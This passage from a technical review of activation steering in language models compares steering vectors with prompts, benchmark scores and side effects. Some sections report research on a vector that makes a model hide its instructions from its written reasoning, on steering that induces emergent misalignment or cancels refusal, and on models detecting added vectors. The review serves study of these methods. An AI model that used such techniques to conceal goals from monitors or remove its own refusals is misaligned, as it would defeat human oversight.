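Many vectors also behaved differently on new tasks. The team had tuned them on short general questions, then used them for 125 summaries and 100 emails. The effects of the vectors for second-person writing and headers became much weaker in both models, while the effect of the tweet-style vector became stronger. Some of these differences may come from the scoring, because the new tasks used a different judge model and scale.

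Combining vectors caused a further loss. Each of the five methods tested for applying two vectors at once lowered trait expression by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, compared with using one vector. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the requested styles.

Part of this loss comes from averaging the vectors. One method scales each vector to length one, averages them and multiplies the result by a fixed number, which was 58 at layer 20 of Qwen. Each vector therefore contributes a length of 29 when two are combined and 14.5 when four are. The researchers acknowledge that the multiplier probably has to rise as more vectors are added. They did not prompt the models for the same combinations of styles, so we don't know how much better a prompt would do.

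### Larger models

Ali and colleagues found that the refusal vector has less effect in larger Llama 2 models, which would be a serious limitation if it held generally. They suggest that a larger model has more layers after the intervention, and that the extra computation weakens the vector's effect. But they studied only one behaviour and did not test stronger vectors, which may have worked in the larger models.

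A broader comparison, *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025), found the opposite trend. It used vectors and prompts to control the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries in 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Both methods were more effective in larger models, but prompts gained more. Steering had a stronger effect than prompting in small models and about the same effect in large ones.

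On a scale where 0 is neutral, the smallest Llama model's summaries of news articles had an average sentiment of −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt that asked for optimism. With the steering vector, the average was 0.20 at a coefficient of 1 and 0.79 at 2. Only the vector at a coefficient of 2 made the model noticeably toxic, and it also degraded the text.

Combining a prompt with a steering vector had the strongest effect for every property and model. In Gemma 3 12B, a prompt and a vector with a coefficient of 0.5 moved the average sentiment to about 0.5, while the vector alone needed a coefficient of about 1.5. Braun and colleagues recommend the combination because it achieves the same change with a weaker vector, which damages the summary less.

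### How AxBench scores steering

These comparisons use different behaviours and mostly score control separately from quality. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that combines both in a single score and covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in each test.

For each concept, every trained method gets the same 144 short texts, half of which contain the concept. The model then answers ten ordinary instructions while the researchers steer it towards the concept at 14 strengths. They use five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to calculate the final score. For the prompting baseline, another language model writes a prompt that asks for the concept, and the researchers put this prompt before each instruction.

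A judge model gives each response 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it includes the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0. The harmonic mean therefore punishes a single weakness more than an ordinary average does:

| Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
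|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.00 |

The original results for two sizes of Gemma 2 were:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (finetuning with small added matrices) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
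| ReFT-r1 (vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

A prompt doesn't act at a particular layer, but its score varies between columns because each column has its own set of concepts.

At layer 20 of the 2B model, prompting scored 0.731 and difference-in-means vectors scored 0.178. A method would get these scores if 37% and 9% of its responses, respectively, were perfect and the rest scored 0, so prompting was also far from reliable. Prompting improved greatly in the larger model, but the vectors did not.

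Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects whether a text contains the concept. At the same layer, the difference in means and the linear probe both had an AUROC of 0.946, slightly above the 0.921 for asking a language model. Both detected concepts very well but steered badly, and the probe's steering score was only half that of the difference in means. This confirms on a large scale that the best direction for detecting a concept need not be the best one for producing it.

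The training texts may have put the difference-in-means method at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained the concept, and the Gemma model wrote the ones that didn't, in response to different instructions, so the vector probably includes some of GPT-4o-mini's style. Matched contrast pairs from one model would have avoided this.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

The low scores for sparse autoencoders disappointed many interpretability researchers. Sparse autoencoders learn thousands of feature directions without labelled data, and researchers then label each feature with a concept, usually by giving a language model the texts that activate it. These directions were supposed to save researchers the work of building a vector for each concept.

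Bad labels could explain some of the failures. A feature that responds to texts about bridges might not make the model write about bridges. When Wu and colleagues used their labelled texts to pick the feature that best detected each concept, the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, had more success matching features to concepts in a different way. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and compared the tags with how often each feature was active. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, dropped features that seemed unlikely to steer well, and selected the 50 best matches. In Gemma 2 9B, features from several forums came close to the LoRA score of about 0.6, but prompting still did better.

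Both results can be right, because the two studies chose features differently. AxBench starts with a random feature and its existing label, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched thousands of features for the pairs that matched best. When they repeated AxBench's procedure with 100 random features, they got similarly low scores. Their common, simple topics also seem to have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. They showed that some features can steer a model well, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find a suitable feature for it.

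Steering with Jørgensen and Hansen's features got the concept into the output almost as well as prompting did, so most of the remaining gap came from relevance and fluency. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for checking what a feature represents than for controlling a model in practice.

### Vectors trained to steer

Three teams that trained their vectors, instead of taking differences between activations, reported much higher scores in 2026. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which steers at all layers and sets the strength for each token, reached 0.871 in Gemma-2-2B. Bao and colleagues' vectors for four prompt tokens reached 0.803 on the same scale in that model.

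Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained one constant vector per layer and added it at every token. They reported 0.87 for this method and 0.21 for CAA in the same model. The CAA score is close to the original results for the difference in means, so the two sets of tests are probably comparable. If so, constant vectors beat the original prompt's score of 0.731 and did as well as vectors whose strength varied between tokens. In their own experiments on persona traits, Heyman and Vandeputte also found that varying the strength made little difference when they steered every layer.

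Training a vector does not guarantee that it will steer well. In the original benchmark, a simple trained vector applied only at layer 20 of the 2B model scored 0.001, while Wu and colleagues' better method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.509 at the same layer. Steering every layer probably helps, but the methods also differ in other ways, so the scores do not isolate the reason some methods do better.

Gröger and colleagues also compared their trained vectors with three kinds of extracted vector on nine other behaviours in 18 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained vectors averaged 0.68 and the best extracted vector 0.17. The gap was largest for tasks such as copying the input or returning its last word, where the trained vectors scored 0.87 and the best extracted vector 0.10. The correct output for these tasks depends on the input, so the constant vectors must be triggering a computation the model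 can already perform, as function vectors do.

The extracted vectors may point too far from a direction that works. When Gröger and colleagues rotated their trained vectors, at least 90% of the effect remained up to 34 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.83), and half remained at 50 degrees (0.64). The vectors were more sensitive to length, since they kept 90% of the effect only at 0.80 to 1.34 times their trained strength.

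In larger models, prompting has still outperformed steering vectors in most of these tests. Bao and colleagues' four-token vectors did worse than prompting in Gemma-2-9B but slightly better in Qwen2.5-32B.

### Why a prompt can beat a vector

The difference in means was a poor choice of vector in the original AxBench tests, since the same model responded well to trained vectors. The original scores therefore don't show that prompts do something no fixed vector can, at least for the concepts in the benchmark. However, the training methods use a different vector at each layer, so their success doesn't show that a concept corresponds to a single direction throughout the model.

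The overall score also combines control over the concept with text quality. A vector that fully includes the concept but makes the text less relevant and less fluent gets 2, 1 and 1 points, for a score of 1.20. A prompt that only partly includes the concept but keeps the text fully relevant and fluent gets 1, 2 and 2 points, for a score of 1.50. The prompt scores higher even though the vector had more effect on the concept.

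If a prompt works better than a steering vector, it must change something the vector doesn't, or avoid some of the damage the vector does. Suppose a model mentions the Golden Gate Bridge only if two numbers in its activation are both high. The first represents the bridge, and the second represents whether the sentence has a suitable place to mention it. A prompt raises both numbers at the right moment, while a steering vector raises only the first. Only the prompt makes the model mention the bridge, but it would stop working if the first number were held down. In this example, the prompt acts through the vector's direction even though the vector is a poor substitute for the prompt.

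A vector that matches or beats a prompt may work in a different way. Gröger and colleagues compared the changes caused by finetuning with those caused by in-context examples. Finetuning moved most inputs in a common direction, and the trained vectors pointed roughly the same way. With in-context examples, more of the change differed from input to input, and the common part was nearly at right angles to that of finetuning. A constant vector can therefore reproduce what finetuning achieves without making the same changes as in-context examples.

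Questions on which steering backfires are more direct evidence about directions than average scores. If adding a vector makes a behaviour less likely on a third of the questions, the model cannot be producing the behaviour on those questions by moving along that direction. An instruction may also backfire on some questions. If prompts and vectors worked through the same direction, we would expect them to fail on the same questions. Running the same questions with an instruction instead of the vector would test this.

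## What else a steering vector changes

Researchers name a steering vector after the contrast they used to build it, and most tests measure only the behaviour in the name. But a vector can change other behaviours too. The empathy vectors, for example, often changed parts of empathy they were not built for. Researchers have to measure behaviours the vector was not supposed to affect to find such effects.

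### Five traits and one shared effect

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, built vectors to steer Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B on five traits of AI agents: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference to the user. Yap trained a linear probe to detect each trait from sparse-autoencoder features, then converted the probe into a direction in the residual stream. In 50 test scenarios, the model could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question.

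Yap found the overlap by measuring each vector's effect on every trait. The table gives these effects as Cohen's d, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.8 is usually considered large. The deference score is the autonomy score with its sign reversed, so it is not in the table.

| Vector added | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
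| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

None of the five vectors had its largest effect on the trait it was made for. Adding the persistence vector made the model less persistent, and adding the deference vector made it less deferential. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes similar reversals in several models, where a direction that is useful for detecting a concept suppresses that concept when added. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly move the model along one "agency axis", from deferring to the user to acting independently.

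The evidence for this is better for some vectors than for others. Yap counts a run as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything, so a model that stops using its tools gets a perfect score. The persistence and risk vectors reduced questions to the user, but their effects on tool use were not statistically significant, so these vectors may have just made the model do less. The other three vectors did make it act more, though in different ways. With the autonomy vector, 48% of the model's tool calls ran code, whereas with the tool-use vector, applied at a higher strength, 88% were web searches.

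The shared axis is a pattern in the model's behaviour, not a direction the vectors have in common. The highest cosine similarity between any two vectors was 0.086. Most of them came from different layers, where the comparison means little, but the tool-use and risk vectors came from the same layer and had a similarity of −0.065. Several unrelated directions can apparently change whether the model asks or acts, and a prompt could do so through yet another direction.

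### A "hiding" vector that meant something else

In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) looked for a direction that makes a model hide its goal. They wrote pairs of system prompts that gave the model the same goal, but only one prompt in each pair told it to keep the goal out of its written reasoning. They used CAA to build a vector from these pairs. When they added the vector to MiniMax-M2.5, a large open model, the model stopped mentioning its instructions but still followed them.

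Shi and colleagues conclude from two checks that this vector means "do not reference the system prompt", although it looks like a vector for concealing a goal. They first converted the vector into scores for words. From about layer 30 of 62, the top words concerned the system prompt and strict obedience to instructions, not the goals. They also subtracted the vector while the model was under orders to hide its goal, and the model revealed the goal but also recited the rest of its instructions. The contrast pairs explain why the vector has this meaning, since their prompts differed only in a ban on phrases such as "based on my instructions".

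The vector also changed less than its original name implies. Steering cut the share of responses that explicitly referred to instructions from 43.8% to 21.9%, but a second model that read the reasoning suspected a hidden instruction about as often as before. In a repeat with Qwen3-14B, that share fell only from 7.5% to 6.5%. A random vector of the same length raised it to 12.5%, so the direction matters in that model too, although its effect is small.

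A steering vector can also be mislabelled because of how researchers sort their examples. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers vectors built by contrasting a model's correct and incorrect answers to logic questions. If most of the errors are on questions with the same correct answer, the vector will capture a preference for one answer label instead of better reasoning. The paper proposes testing the vector on a different logical rule, where a preference for one answer label should not help.

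### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Finetuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector can transfer this effect. They finetuned six models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, gave the original and finetuned versions the same coding requests, and averaged the difference in their activations to get a vector. They then added this vector, multiplied by 3, to the original model's activations.

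The table shows how often each model gave a harmful and coherent answer to 313 harmful requests, most of which had nothing to do with code.

| Model | Original | Finetuned | Original with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
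| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.4% |

On a second set of 300 requests, the rates with the vector ranged from 15% to 62%, again higher than after finetuning in every model. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering causes worse misalignment than finetuning, but the comparison is uneven because a coefficient of 3 triples the average shift that finetuning caused.

As a control, they built a vector in the same way from 6,000 examples of secure code. With this vector added, Qwen3.5-27B gave no harmful answers to either set of requests, and nearly all of its answers were coherent. This suggests that the finetuning procedure was not the cause, but the team did not scale the two vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vector may have been too short to have much effect. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice all raised the rate of harmful answers.

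These tests use direct requests for harmful help, so the vector may mainly weaken refusal rather than make the model generally malicious. Earlier work on emergent misalignment found broad misbehaviour on open-ended questions even in models that could still refuse such requests. Steering for other purposes can also weaken or strengthen a model's safety behaviour. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) attribute these effects to overlap between the steering vectors and the directions involved in refusal.

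### Can a model detect an added vector?

Safety tests that use steering usually assume that the model cannot tell it is being steered. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) finetuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report when a vector had been added and to name its concept. They made each vector by subtracting the average activation for 152 neutral words, such as "table", from the activation for a prompt like "Tell me about London". In half of the detection examples, the model had to report the vector and name its concept. The rest were negative examples, with no vector, a random vector, or a question that suggested the wrong concept.

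The trained models could also detect and name added vectors for 121 concepts that were not in the training data. Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% of the vectors, up from 7.9% before training, and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. Llama 3 8B did worst, with 43.3% for detection and 29.1% for naming. None of the seven models reported a vector that wasn't there in the main test, but Gemma 2 9B did so in 4–6% of trials in a separate comparison of token positions.

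Detection depended on the vector's direction. Vectors built for the same concepts by logistic regression had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the training method's vectors, and the model detected 91% of them. First principal components had a similarity of only 0.29, and the model detected 1% of them.

Learning to detect steering did not help the models resist it. In all five models tested, vectors for wrong answers succeeded more often after the training, partly because the untrained models more often produced garbled text, which did not count as a success. The training also lowered Gemma's score on grade-school maths from 82.8% to 13.0%.

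Some models can detect vectors without such training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of added concepts, with almost no false alarms. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by first giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Smaller models can appear to detect vectors when they do not. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that adding a vector to Llama-3.1-8B made it more inclined to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater.

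### Does detection mean that the state is unnatural?

If a model can tell that someone has changed its activations, prompts may rarely produce such activations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's results at different vector strengths give this some support. At a coefficient of 1, their vector is as long as the difference in activations between a prompt about the concept and an average neutral one, so it causes roughly the same shift as a real mention. Gemma detected 56% of vectors at that size, none at half the size and 94% at double. It therefore detected vectors reliably only when they were larger than a typical prompt's effect.

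However, the trained model does not detect unnatural states in general. Random vectors surely produce states unlike any that a prompt produces, yet the model correctly denied that a concept was present for 94% of them, because it had been trained to. So if the model fails to detect a vector, that is no evidence that the resulting state is normal. A more direct test would use ordinary texts that move the activation as far along a concept's direction as the added vector does, and count how often the model wrongly reports an added vector.

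No prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering, but one might come close. In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, a small Llama model stopped refusing harmful requests after 32 to 64 in-context examples of compliance, just as it did when they subtracted a refusal vector. But its activations were farther from the steered ones with the examples than without them, so the two methods produced similar behaviour from very different internal states. The overall distance doesn't show whether both methods shifted the activations along the refusal direction.

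### How angle and length contribute to damage

Strong steering can hide a side effect by making the model's answers incoherent. In another test on Qwen3.5-27B, Cao and colleagues found that the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% at a coefficient of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5, where only 4 of the 313 answers were coherent.

Adding a vector changes both the direction of an activation and its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated these effects in seven models. Probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity worked almost as well when every activation was scaled to the same length, whereas probes given only the length did little better than chance. The concept is therefore mostly in the direction, though length matters for a different reason.

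Suppose an activation has length 10 and is at right angles to the concept's direction, and the aim is a cosine similarity of 0.7 with that direction. The vector to add must have length

10 × 0.7 / √(1 − 0.7²) = 9.8

The new activation has length √(10² + 9.8²) = 14.0. One could instead rotate the activation to the same angle and either keep its length at 10 or increase it modestly.

| Method | Part along the concept | Everything else | Length | Cosine similarity |
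|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Vector added | 9.8 | 10 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Rotated, same length | 7.0 | 7.1 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Rotated, 1.2 times the length | 8.4 | 8.6 | 12 | 0.7 |

If an activation of length 10 starts perpendicular to the concept's direction, rotating it to a similarity of 0.7 without changing its length shrinks the part unrelated to the concept from 10 to 7.1. Aparin and Gaintseva found that, at this similarity, making the rotated activations 1.2 times as long reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the intended behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that a fixed length leaves too little room for other information.

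That can't be the whole explanation, because each layer rescales its input, so the next layer receives the same input from all three steered activations. The difference probably arises as later layers add updates to the running sum. An update of a given size changes the direction of a short activation more than that of a long one, and can more easily outweigh what remains of the original content.

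The same vector also has different effects on different tokens. The vector in the example would give a similarity of only 0.44 if added to an activation of length 20. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, point out that activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so a coefficient that works early in a model may be too weak later. They rotate activations to avoid this problem.

Researchers disagree about whether making activations longer is harmless. *Selective Steering* (2026) attributes garbled output, such as text that switches language mid-sentence, to changes in activation length, and reports fluent text from a method that preserves length. But that method also steers only selected layers, which may explain the improvement.

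Angle and length together don't determine the damage, because some directions are more harmful than others. At a coefficient of 3, Yap's tool-use vector was larger than the deference vector relative to the typical size of the activations (12.8 against 10.2). Yet the model still made tool calls in 74% of scenarios with the tool-use vector and in none with the deference vector. The two vectors were applied at different layers, however. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports that vectors for mathematical concepts, at high strength, made a model write text in which 94% of the words were connectives such as "so" and "therefore", while random directions did not have this effect.
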